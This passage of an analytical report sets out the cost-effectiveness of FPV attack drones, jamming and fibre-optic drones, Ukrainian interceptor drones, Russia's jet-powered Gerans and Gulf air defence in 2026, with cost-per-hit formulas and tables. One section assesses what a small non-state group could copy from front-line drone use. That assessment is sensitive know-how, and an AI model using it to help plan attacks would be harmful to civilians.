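Output rose again in 2026. Yehor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPVs during the year (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). Russia planned to make 7.3 million, according to Ukrainian intelligence. President Zelensky put Ukraine's annual drone output, counting all types, at 10 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Foreign money pays for part of Ukraine's production. The defence ministry credited its partners when it announced in October that deliveries were running at almost 3.7 times the 2025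 level (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

The price of a basic FPV drone has stayed at around $400 to $500. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes an exchange with a cost ratio of 47,500 to 1. Like the 85 to 1 cost ratio between a Patriot missile and a Shahed, this is the ratio for a single rare shot.

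### What a hit costs

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that his team's drones hit their intended target and exploded in 43 per cent of sorties. Russian jamming brought down 31 per cent. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning caused about 3 per cent to fail, and interference from other drones at least another 3 per cent. In about 10 per cent, the drone reached the target but its charge did not explode. That leaves roughly 10 per cent for misses, dead batteries and collisions with trees or power lines.

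Each sortie used about $500 of materiel, so the cost per target struck was

*C* = $500 / 0.43 ≈ $1,160

Jajcay's success rate drops to between 20 and 30 per cent when he includes the missions his team had to refuse because of weather, faults or interference. Those missions used up no drones, so they do not belong in the formula. But they matter to a commander who needs a target hit at a particular moment, because the team could do it only about one time in four. A quarter of the drones also had a fault that kept them on the ground. If the $500 does not cover those drones, each hit cost about $1,550.

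National figures give a rough check. Ukrainian FPV and bomber drones made 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes in 2025, according to the defence minister's count in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). That implies a success rate of 27 per cent for the 3 million FPVs delivered, or 34 per cent for the roughly 2.4 million implied by Molloy's monthly figure. At $500 a drone, each strike cost between $1,500 and $1,800. The real cost per FPV strike is probably higher because bombers made some of the strikes, although counting unfilmed hits would lower it.

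Strikes per drone delivered look lower in the first months of 2026. Fedirko told RBC-Ukraine that by April the forces had received over 92 per cent of the previous year's total, or about 2.8 million FPVs. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted about 529,000 verified strikes by drones of every kind between January and the end of April (*Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, 2026). That is at most one strike for every five FPVs delivered. Either units were building up stocks or each hit was taking more drones than before.

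The best units do much better than the average. Robert Brovdi commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military. His forces spend $878 on materiel for each Russian soldier they kill, not counting the cost of the people who fly the drones, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site summarising a profile in The Economist. At $500 a drone, that is fewer than two drones per kill.

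### One Javelin or 130 drones

Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin, the American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, buys more than 130 FPV drones. Even if only one in ten succeeds, he argues, the drones have 13 times the effect for the same money, at over four times the range. His assumed success rate is lower than any of the measured rates. At 43 per cent, 130 drones would hit about 56 times. He also assumes that every Javelin hits, which favours the missile.

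The weakness in this comparison is that it treats a hit by an FPV as equal to a hit by a Javelin. Jack Watling of RUSI, who spent time with Ukrainian assault and drone units in 2025, reports in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) that armoured vehicles with suitable modifications can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair. If one drone in ten hits its target, 130 drones score about as many hits as one such vehicle can survive, and the thirteenfold advantage disappears. At a 43 per cent success rate, they might destroy four or five such vehicles. One hit is usually enough against a lorry or a motorcycle, but no one would fire a Javelin at those anyway.

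Most targets that FPVs hit could be hit with a mortar instead. Jajcay puts the cost of a mortar shell at less than $100, so the price of one FPV hit would buy at least eleven shells. A good mortar crew can land rounds on a target in under five minutes, even in the dark, in fog or under jamming. Jajcay's FPV team took about 15 minutes in the best conditions. Drones with night vision cost twice as much as the basic model, and in a Ukrainian winter it is dark for 14 hours a day. He could not remember hitting anything beyond mortar range, so the drones' longer range did little except let the pilot stay farther from the enemy. Watling likewise found that most FPV kills happen within 3 kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions.

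Fedirko, by contrast, says FPVs cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from 20 minutes or several hours to a few minutes. Both can be right, because he was comparing FPVs with artillery, which usually belongs to another unit, while Jajcay was thinking of mortars that the troops have with them. An FPV is a large improvement for an infantry company with no mortars or no shells, which was Ukraine's position in 2023.

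Davis's calculation also leaves out people, though he says that more drones currently require more people. Ukraine's basic course for drone pilots takes about five weeks, and real proficiency takes months. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped the course and learned at the front. The drone has no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator gives the pilot directions to the target, usually while watching video from a reconnaissance drone. A reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, according to Watling. An FPV pilot has to stay in one place while flying. Russian forces search for pilots and attack them, and have pushed them further from the front.

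If *s* is what all this support costs per sortie, the formula becomes

*C* = (*a* + *s*) / (1 − *q*)

No one has published a value for *s*. If it were $200 per sortie, a figure invented for illustration, one of Jajcay's hits would cost $1,630 instead of $1,160. The table compares the different estimates at $500 per drone, with a Javelin costing as much as 130 drones. Its last row counts only the strikes that no other weapon could have made. Jajcay put these at a single-digit percentage of missions, and the row uses 5 per cent.

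| Basis | Share that succeed | Cost per success | Successes for the price of one Javelin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one-in-ten assumption | 10% | $5,000 | 13 |
| One front-line team, 2024 to 2025 | 43% | $1,160 | 56 |
| The same team with $200 of support per sortie | 43% | $1,630 | 40 |
| All of Ukraine in 2025, per drone delivered | 27% | $1,830 | 36 |
| The same team, strikes that only an FPV could make | 5% | $10,000 | 6 or 7 |

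By any of these measures, FPVs are a cheap way to hit soft targets. They are a poor substitute for a Javelin against a well-protected tank, and they cost more to use than a mortar that has ammunition.

### What drones' share of the losses means

Small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment by early 2025, according to RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*. In 2026 the Kyiv Independent put their share of all battlefield casualties at around 80 per cent. Both figures cover every kind of small drone, including reusable ones that drop grenades. Fedirko attributes about 60 per cent of Russian losses in 2025 to FPVs alone.

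These shares don't show what would have happened without the drones. The vast majority of Jajcay's sorties went against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit. Commanders had FPVs available and did not pay for them, so they used them to make sure of these targets. If a mortar disables a vehicle and an FPV then finishes it off on camera, the vehicle will count as a drone kill in a tally of video-confirmed strikes. Ukrainian units also have a reason to record every strike, because the defence ministry gives them points for verified hits, which they can exchange for equipment. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine publicly claimed, because Russian crews recover and repair many of the guns that are hit.

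CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* recommends that trained operations researchers test such claims, and predicts that drones will mainly extend other weapons. Senior Ukrainian drone officers seem to agree, having told Watling that Ukraine uses FPVs very inefficiently because it lacks alternatives.

The Russian army has changed how it fights. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front in May 2023, and 23 within 70 kilometres of the entire front line in the first 24 days of August 2025. Russian assault groups shrank from 30–50 men early in the war to 2–4, Firsov told RBC-Ukraine.

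Dispersing its troops costs Russia little money and lowers *V*, the damage a drone can do, because a drone that once threatened a loaded troop carrier now threatens two men on foot. Ukraine's cost per hit may stay the same while the value of each hit falls. Dispersed troops cannot attack in strength, but the tactic has suited an army willing to lose infantry, and small groups can slip through gaps that Ukraine's shortage of soldiers leaves in its line. Drones can inflict losses on these groups but do not always stop them.

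### Jamming and optical fibre

Jamming was the main technical defence against FPVs. OSW quotes an estimate that the two sides together may have lost up to 75 per cent of their drones to it in 2024. That is far above Jajcay's 31 per cent, partly because his team could decline missions when it expected interference.

A jammer can stop any number of drones, so it costs almost nothing per drone and the cost-exchange ratio strongly favours the defender. But it also stops the defender's own drones. Jajcay's team sometimes could not fly for hours while Ukrainian jammers ran, and infantry who heard a drone switched on their portable jammers without waiting to learn whose it was. A jammer also gives away its position by transmitting, as Davis points out. Both sides changed their drones' radio links in response to jamming, often within 12 weeks by his account. By 2025 drones used such a wide range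 of frequencies that jammers along the front could not cover them all, according to Molloy.

Optical fibre replaces the radio link. As it flies, the drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable adds weight, so the drone can carry less explosive, and it catches on trees. With 10 kilometres of cable, the drone cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one in mid-2025.

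A fibre-optic drone at twice the price of a radio drone has to succeed twice as often to match its cost per hit. Suppose the cable prevents only failures caused by jamming and interference. In Jajcay's figures these caused 37 per cent of all sorties to fail, and 43 of every 63 remaining sorties, or 68 per cent, succeeded. If the drones lost to interference would otherwise have done as well as the rest, a $1,000 fibre-optic drone would cost about $1,460 per hit, compared with $1,160 for the radio version. Whatever the rate of other failures, the two cost the same per hit when radio drones lose half their sorties to jamming. If they lose 75 per cent, a hit by radio drone costs $2,900, twice as much as a hit by fibre-optic drone. The cable therefore saved money only on the most heavily jammed parts of the front. As cable gets cheaper, the break-even point falls. Some makers have instead tried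 terminal guidance, in which software flies the last stretch after the link fails.

Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones in quantity. It brought them to the battlefield in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region, according to OSW. The Ukrainian army had tried them in 2023 but dropped them to concentrate on AI guidance, and it received its first regular deliveries in April 2025. About 90 per cent of the fibre on the market came from China. By January 2026 both sides' drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, Molloy reports, and some have since flown 40 to 50. Soldiers rely on physical defences against them, and demand for hunting shotguns has risen sharply.

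Neither side has kept a lead for long, and each technical improvement has given an advantage for months at most. In May 2026 the Institute for the Study of War judged that Ukraine had regained an overall drone advantage (*Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, 2026). Since 2023, a $500 drone has been able to destroy a lorry from several kilometres away, though lorries are now a less common target.

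### What a small group could copy

Actors with few resources can acquire FPV drones. Volunteers working at home produced them before the Ukrainian state did, and insurgents in several countries now fly them too. Formal training is not essential either, since many Ukrainian pilots learned on the job.

A small group could not match the rate at which Ukrainian brigades use FPVs. OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred a month and needs about 2,500. At $500 each, 2,500 drones would cost $1.25 million a month, not counting reconnaissance drones, repair shops or the training of pilots to replace those killed. Gilli and Gilli's argument about supporting systems, which fitted large armed drones in 2016, also fits this use of small ones quite well.

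However, a group planning a few attacks does not need to hold a front. It may face no jammers and no one hunting its pilots, which would remove the largest single cause of failure in Jajcay's figures. But it would have no brigade to supply its navigator with video, and even with an army's munitions, the charge failed to explode in one sortie in ten. The front-line success rates are therefore a poor forecast for such a group, which could do better or worse. They are a better guide to what happens after the first few attacks, once the other side has bought jammers.

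A working copy of a new drone can be built long before it can be produced in quantity. According to Molloy, the first documented Russian fibre-optic FPV appeared in March 2024, and Ukrainians had reproduced it a week later. But the first deliveries to Ukrainian units came thirteen months after that.

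## Interceptor drones and Russia's jet-powered reply, 2025 and 2026

The workshops that armed racing drones for the front also gave Ukraine its cheapest weapon against the Shahed. Most interceptor drones are FPV drones built for speed, whose pilots ram a Shahed or set off a charge close to it. Ukraine badly needed them by mid-2025, because about 20 per cent of Shaheds were reaching a target and it was using up missiles faster than allies could replace them. The following winter Ukraine was shooting down 95 to 98 per cent of propeller-driven Shaheds, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, and nearly half of those got past the defences in September 2026.

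### A cheap drone and the network behind it

The Sting, a typical interceptor, costs around $2,300 according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Air Force Times puts the price of interceptors at $3,000 to $5,000. The Sting reportedly flies at more than 300 kilometres an hour and can operate about 25 kilometres from its crew. A Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, so a Sting starting 5 kilometres behind one would catch it in under three minutes.

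The crew needs to know where the Shahed is before launching an interceptor, because the interceptor runs on a battery and cannot stay in the air for long. Meduza (2026) describes the network that locates the drones. Radar tracks them, and acoustic sensors identify the Shahed by the sound of its piston engine and determine its heading. Optical and infrared sensors detect passing drones by day and by night. Software combines these reports and sends the drone's position to a crew that can reach it.

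An officer with the call sign Phoenix, who runs drone operations for a National Guard unit called Lazar's Group, told Air Force Times that his crews needed better radar above all. The crews also depend on a network that can fail all at once. In early 2026 SpaceX cut off the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using without permission. This also disrupted Ukrainian units, some of which lost their data feeds and could not intercept anything.

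Accounts differ on how much skill a pilot still needs. Meduza describes interceptors with onboard computers that steer them over the last stretch, so the operator only has to launch towards the target. Phoenix said his pilots mostly fly by hand because the AI features sometimes don't work. Both are probably right, but about different models. Crews also have to cope with fatigue on night shifts and batteries that weaken in the cold.

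Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to its National Security and Defense Council, and front-line units received more than 1,500 a day in December and January. At $3,000 to $5,000 each, the 2025 output cost $300 million to $500 million, about as much as 100 to 170 Patriot missiles. Gilli and Gilli's point about supporting structures also applies to defence, because an army without sensors would have little idea where to send its interceptors.

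### What a kill costs

Interceptor drones destroyed one in three of the aerial targets Ukraine downed in early 2026, its air force told Air Force Times. Around Kyiv, they accounted for more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds downed in February, according to General Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief.

Suppose that an interceptor costs $3,000 and that one attempt in three succeeds. A kill then costs $9,000 on average, and the cost-exchange ratio against a $35,000 Shahed is

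*R* = $3,000 / (1/3 × $35,000) ≈ 0.26

Ukraine spends 26 cents on interceptor drones to stop a dollar's worth of attacking drone, compared with $85 for a Patriot missile. The success rate is uncertain. President Zelensky put it at over 60 per cent on average, but Syrskyi said interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or about one drone for every four sorties.

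| Price of interceptor | Share of attempts that succeed | Cost per kill | Ratio to a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 60% (Zelensky) | $5,000 | 0.14 |
| $3,000 | 33% | $9,000 | 0.26 |
| $3,000 | 24% (February sorties) | $12,600 | 0.36 |
| $5,000 | 24% (February sorties) | $21,000 | 0.60 |

Ukraine comes out ahead in every row. If crews recovered some of the drones that found no target, the February figures overstate the cost.

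Decoys make the exchange less favourable to Ukraine. They made up roughly a third of Russia's mass attacks by early 2026, and shooting down a $3,500 decoy costs $9,000, or 2.6 times the decoy's price. If a third of all kills were decoys, the average Russian drone shot down cost $24,500, and the ratio of interception cost to drone cost rises from 0.26 to 0.37. These figures also leave out the sensors, the crews and their vehicles. Ukraine could spend another $26,000 on this support for each Shahed it stopped before the interception cost more than the drone, or $39 million across February's 1,500 kills.

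Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that interceptors destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March, about double the February total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026). That implies about 16,500 in February, eleven times Syrskyi's figure of 1,500. Fedorov was probably including the small reconnaissance and attack drones that both sides fly at the front, while Syrskyi was probably counting mainly long-range ones. Russia launched 5,131 long-range drones in December 2025, including decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). If February was similar and Ukraine stopped 95 per cent of them, 1,500 kills would be 31 per cent of the drones stopped, close to the air force's "one in three".

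### The jets

Iran unveiled a jet-powered Shahed in 2023, and leaked documents gave its price as $1.4 million. Russia seems to have declined the offer, since only one use of the Iranian model against Ukraine is on record, in January 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). Russia instead developed the Geran-3, a Shahed with a small Chinese jet engine in place of the piston engine. Ukrainians found the first wreckage in June 2025, and Russia first used the drone on a large scale in late July, according to The Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year*. Two faster models followed. The Geran-4 can reach 500 kilometres an hour, and the Geran-5, which looks like a small cruise missile, can reach 600.

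Ukrainian air defences recorded only about 180 Russian jet-powered drones in the whole of 2025. In May 2026 Russia was launching 10 to 12 a day, mostly as experiments. It launched almost 7,500 drones of all types that month, the highest monthly total of the war, and nearly all of them were propeller-driven. Ukraine was stopping around 95 per cent of them at the peak. At that rate about 375 got through in a month, and the campaign had become a poor use of Russia's money.

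Russia switched quickly to jet-powered drones, launching around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian data journalism site Texty. Its total drone launches meanwhile fell to under 6,000 in June and under 5,000 in July. Kyle Glen of the Centre for Information Resilience, who tracks the campaign, explained to The Kyiv Independent that jets are harder and more expensive to build. The share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall in June. Across all types, it was 88 per cent by 27 August and 79 per cent on 31 August. Kyiv had 13 air-raid alerts on 27 August, lasting 15 hours in total.

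| Period | Jets launched | Share of jets stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | about 180 | – |
| June 2026 | 300 to 350 | – |
| July | about 1,500 | – |
| August | more than 2,500 | – |
| September | more than 2,730 | 55% |
| Late October | – | nearly 60% |
| November, largely overnight raids | 2,809 | 73% |
| Last week of November | about 1,100 | 77% |
| Early December | – | 80% |

The September figures come from Zelensky. Air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat had told Reuters a few days earlier that the rate was about 60 per cent for jets and over 90 per cent for piston drones, according to Advance.hr's *Ruski plan za novu generaciju udarnih dronova* (2026).

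Interception rates on some days were much higher than the monthly averages. The air force reported stopping 84 per cent of jet-powered drones on 30 September, a record at the time (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026). Four weeks later the General Staff still put the overall rate at nearly 60 per cent, with 80 per cent in some attacks (Murdoch, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*, 2026). The overall rate did not improve much until November.

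The number of jets launched in November is the least certain figure. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that adds up the air force's daily reports, counted 6,421 drones, including 2,809 jets. It covers night-time raids, though, and Russia sends many of its jets by day. In the last week of the month Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets, or 23 per cent of them, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). That implies about 1,100 jets in seven days, or around 4,800 in a whole month at that pace.

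Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi had forecast that Russia could launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times the roughly 530 he gave for August (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). His August figure cannot be right, at least as a count of all jet-powered drones, because Ihnat counted about 800 in four days at the end of that month.

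Even by the low count for November, jet-powered drones made up 44 per cent of the drones Russia launched and two-thirds of those Ukraine failed to bring down. About 1,140 drones of all types got through, roughly three times as many as in May, although Russia launched more drones in May.

On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, Syrskyi's successor, said that Ukraine was stopping at least 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones and 95 to 100 per cent of the older Shaheds, depending on the weather. He called the remaining 20 per cent of jets "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Jets now make up most of the drones in some raids, including 52 of the 77 in one night's attack (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*).

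### Why speed breaks the cheap defence

The jet-powered Geran-4 is difficult for interceptor drones to stop, but not especially difficult for Patriot crews. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Reactive Drones, told Euromaidan Press that for conventional air defence a jet drone is much like a cruise missile, which Ukraine's missile crews routinely shoot down. A Sting interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour can overtake a Shahed, but it can't catch up with a jet drone flying at 500. It has to meet the jet nearly head-on, with the two closing at about 800 kilometres an hour, or more than 200 metres a second. Kolesnyk expects guidance, tracking and the final approach to reach their technical limits at such speeds, so that a faster interceptor alone won't be enough.

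Jet-powered drones also leave the network less time to respond. A propeller-driven Shahed detected 50 kilometres from a city arrives in 16 minutes, while a jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour arrives in six. Before then, someone has to identify the drone, choose a weapon and pass the position to a crew. Oleksandr Saienko, a former brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that a delay of several dozen seconds may make it impossible to intercept such targets.

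Ukraine had started work on faster interceptors before the summer. Brave1, a state body that funds defence technology, offered 12 projects up to €150,000 each for designs that reach 450 kilometres an hour. By late August four systems were in field tests, and the first jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, had entered service. But a Ukrainian official told The Wall Street Journal that Ukraine had only a few hundred drones able to catch the newest Gerans and needed thousands.

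Drapatyi said that F-16s bring down 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones, and that Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles for its F-16s and its Soviet-designed MiGs.

### What each side pays

Russia's new jet-powered drones have lost much of the Shahed's price advantage. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia depends entirely on Chinese engines, at $35,000 to $40,000 each, for the Geran-4 and Geran-5 (Aris, 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month*). The engine alone costs as much as CSIS assumed for a complete Shahed. At 3,000 drones a month, Russia spends $105 million to $120 million a month on engines.

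Meduza cites estimates that the whole jet drone costs several times as much as the older drone. Three times would be $105,000 and five times $175,000. Zelensky claims that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). If Russia built 36,000 jet drones with that money and spent nothing on the other weapons, each would cost $333,000, which is a loose upper limit. Ukraine has not published the documents behind the claim, and Moscow has not confirmed it.

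Putting those prices into the formula for cost per target struck shows when jet-powered drones are worth buying. The table counts every drone that Ukraine fails to stop as a hit, which overstates Russia's success because some of those drones crash or miss.

| Period | Jet at $105,000 | Jet at $175,000 | Propeller Shahed at $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September (55% of jets stopped, 90% of others) | $233,000 | $389,000 | $350,000 |
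| Last week of November (77% and 91%) | $457,000 | $761,000 | $389,000 |
| Early December (80% and 95%) | $525,000 | $875,000 | $700,000 |

In September a jet at the lower price was the cheapest way for Russia to get a drone through. By the last week of November it cost more per hit than a Shahed even at that price. The December row again somewhat favours the cheaper jet, but only because Drapatyi gave a higher interception rate for the old drones than the General Staff had a week earlier, and a four-point rise to 95 per cent nearly doubles the cost per hit. The safest reading is that jets and Shaheds now cost Russia about the same per hit. Russia still has reason to buy jets, because more of them get through, so a given number of launches does more damage. They also occupy F-16s that Ukraine needs to shoot down cruise missiles.

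Ukraine's cost per kill depends on the weapon it uses. An engineer on one interceptor programme told The Kyiv Independent that his team's faster prototypes cost little more than current models. If a fast interceptor cost $5,000 and one in three succeeded, a kill would cost $15,000, or 0.14 times the price of a $105,000 jet-powered drone. That ratio is better for Ukraine than the one against the old Shahed. Even a $30,000 interceptor with the same success rate would cost slightly less per kill than the Russian drone. Jet engines made Russia's drone expensive, so jet-powered interceptors such as the Alexa Spatium may cost far more than the engineer's.

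Even a small share of missile kills can make the defence cost more than the drones it destroys. If F-16 pilots made 40 per cent of the kills with missiles at $1 million each, the price that CSIS gave for the type used by NASAMS, the average kill would cost at least $400,000, about four times the price of the cheaper jet. That estimate is probably too high. Ukraine shot down around 850 jets in the last week of November, and 40 per cent of that is 340. American factories were making 137 missiles of that type a month when CSIS counted, so pilots must have been using guns, cheaper rockets or older missiles for many of their kills. If interceptor drones at $15,000 each made all the other kills, million-dollar missiles could make about one kill in eleven before the average kill cost more than the cheaper jet.

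The aircraft are scarce and cost money to fly. Nobody has published how many hours they fly against drones or what Ukraine gives up elsewhere by using them this way, so the real cost ratio against jet-powered drones is unknown. It was probably above 1 in autumn 2026.

### Who counts the drones

Nearly all of these numbers come from Ukraine. Its air force, General Staff, president and prime minister supply the launch totals and interception rates, and its military intelligence supplies the figures for Russia's output and engine prices. Russia publishes no comparable figures for its own launches. Vladimir Putin said in September that Ukraine had no "antidote" to the new Gerans, which was false even on the worst Ukrainian figures.

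Officials have reasons both to overstate and to understate the interception rate. A high rate reflects well on the air force, and units now earn five times the usual reward points for shooting down a jet-powered drone, so they have a motive to claim doubtful kills. But a low rate strengthens Ukraine's case for more missiles. In August, while the rate was falling, Zelensky said publicly that he wanted 5 per cent of the American Patriot stock to get through the winter.

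There is strong evidence that the jets exist and of roughly how they work. Meduza cites photographs of wreckage, including engines, video of interceptions and strikes, and technical details that Russian media and soldiers have shared. Military intelligence's August estimate that Russia was making about 3,000 a month is also plausible, since Russia launched more than 2,500 that month and 2,730 in September. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises the president on technology, wrote that Russia was launching the jets practically straight from the factory. Military intelligence's forecasts have been less accurate. In May it estimated capacity at up to 500 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month and expected mass production of the Geran-3 later in the year, but by August Russia had stopped making the Geran-3.

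Outside counts of launches agree with the Ukrainian ones. Anokhin's count of 5,131 for December 2025 is close to the figure of about 5,100 in Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 16 January 2026* (2026), but both may rest on the Ukrainian air force's daily reports.

Damage on the ground is harder to dispute than interception rates, and it has got worse. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* found a sharp rise in reported damage between 2023 and early 2026. According to the United Nations, civilian deaths in October 2026 were 95 per cent higher than a year before. Rannou (2026) reported in *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* that Texty detected more than 630 drones over the city itself between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as in the same weeks of 2025. These figures support the claim that more drones are getting through, although ballistic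 missiles and glide bombs account for some of the deaths. They cannot show whether the interception rate is 70 or 80 per cent, for which the only evidence is Ukraine's own claims.

### How long each advantage lasted

In mid-2025 Russia was paying about $175,000 per target struck with Shaheds. By the winter, with 95 per cent of them failing, it was paying $700,000, and Ukraine could stop a Shahed for about $9,000. Under the rule set out earlier, either change alone would have ended Russia's advantage, which had lasted roughly six to eight months. Ukraine has now held the advantage against the propeller Shahed for about a year, but its lead over the Russian campaign as a whole lasted only from the winter to June or July 2026, when jet-powered drones arrived in large numbers. By then the interceptors' reputation had led the United States to call in Ukrainian crews to help protect its bases in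 the Gulf.

Russia's jet-powered drones gained an advantage in July, but the share getting past air defences fell from 45 per cent in September to 20 per cent in early December. At a constant price per drone, Russia was then paying 2.25 times as much per hit as it had three months earlier. By that measure, the advantage lasted about five months. The drones may still have an advantage in how much they cost the defender to shoot down, since F-16s were still making a large share of the kills.

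Ukraine had more than a year's warning of Russia's jet-powered drones. Its military intelligence reported in February 2025 that Russia was setting up production, and the first wreckage was found that June, thirteen months before Russia launched 1,500 of the jets in a month. Texty blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to see what was coming. The engineer who spoke to The Kyiv Independent said the jets' slow arrival had given his team time to adapt its designs. Both accounts fit the situation at the end of August, when Ukraine had working prototypes but only a few hundred drones that could intercept the jets. Defence industry sources told the BBC then that they expected to have a solution within a month. The interception rate took about three months to reach 80 per cent.

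## Iranian drones against American and Gulf defences in 2026

Ukraine had just learned to stop a propeller-driven Shahed for about $9,000 when Iran began launching the drone at countries that still relied on missiles for defence. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel started bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at American bases and at the Gulf monarchies that host many of them. A ceasefire on 8 April held only partly, fighting resumed in July, and Kuwait and Bahrain were again under attack on 18 November (Alashray, 2026, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*). The Gulf states have far more money than Ukraine, so the war shows how the relative cost of drones and air defence affects a rich defender.

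### Launches and interceptions

CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* reported Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that Iran had launched 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones by 4 March. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counted 1,422 drones and 246 missiles aimed at the United Arab Emirates (UAE) alone between 1 and 8 March. These made up 55 per cent of all the strikes it recorded, which implies a total of about 3,000. Drones accounted for 71 per cent of all recorded strikes, and their share ranged from about 85 per cent in the UAE and Saudi Arabia to about a third in Qatar.

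The first wave was by far the largest. The UAE's defence ministry published running totals, and the daily averages in the table come from subtracting one total from the next.

| Period | Drones | Per day | Ballistic missiles | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 3 March | 812 | 203 | 186 | 47 |
| 4 to 11 March | 702 | 88 | 82 | 10 |
| 12 to 31 March | 463 | 23 | 165 | 8 |
| 1 April to 4 May, mostly ceasefire | 283 | 8 | 116 | 3 |

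The first row comes from ARY News' *UAE defence ministry says majority of 186 Iranian missiles intercepted* (2026). The later totals come from Janes, WAM's *UAE air defences intercept six ballistic missiles, seven cruise missiles, 39 drones* (2026) and Arab Times' *UAE Intercepts 12 Missiles, 4 UAVs, and 3 Cruise Missiles* (2026).

By 3 March the UAE said it had destroyed 755 of the 812 drones, or 93 per cent, and 172 of the 186 missiles. Of the other 14 missiles, 13 fell into the sea and one landed on Emirati territory. The drone figure is close to the 90 per cent that CSIS calculated for Ukraine up to the end of 2024. At $35,000 a drone, Iran paid about $500,000 for each of the 57 that got past the defences. At the lower estimate of $7,000 for an Iranian-built Shahed, it paid about $100,000.

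The ministry's later totals cover only the weapons it engaged, so they can't be used to calculate an interception rate. Regional totals don't give a reliable rate either. Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and the UAE together claimed 500 missiles and 1,300 drones by 3 March, and CSIS thought this was probably too many. The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies, said in June that its members had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones (Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026)). In November he told the United Nations that Iran had fired over 7,000 at them, according to Kossaify's *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations* (2026). Both statements can be true, but dividing one by the other doesn't show how many got through.

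### What the first days cost

*Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), by the American think tank FPRI, estimated that American and Gulf crews fired 943 Patriot missiles in four days, about 18 months of production. At FPRI's price of $4.5 million each, the missiles cost $4.2 billion. Gulf crews fired nearly twice as many as American crews, which puts the American share at roughly 330 missiles, or $1.5 billion. CSIS used a different method and reached a similar figure of $1.7 billion for all American interceptors in the first 100 hours, with a range from $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion.

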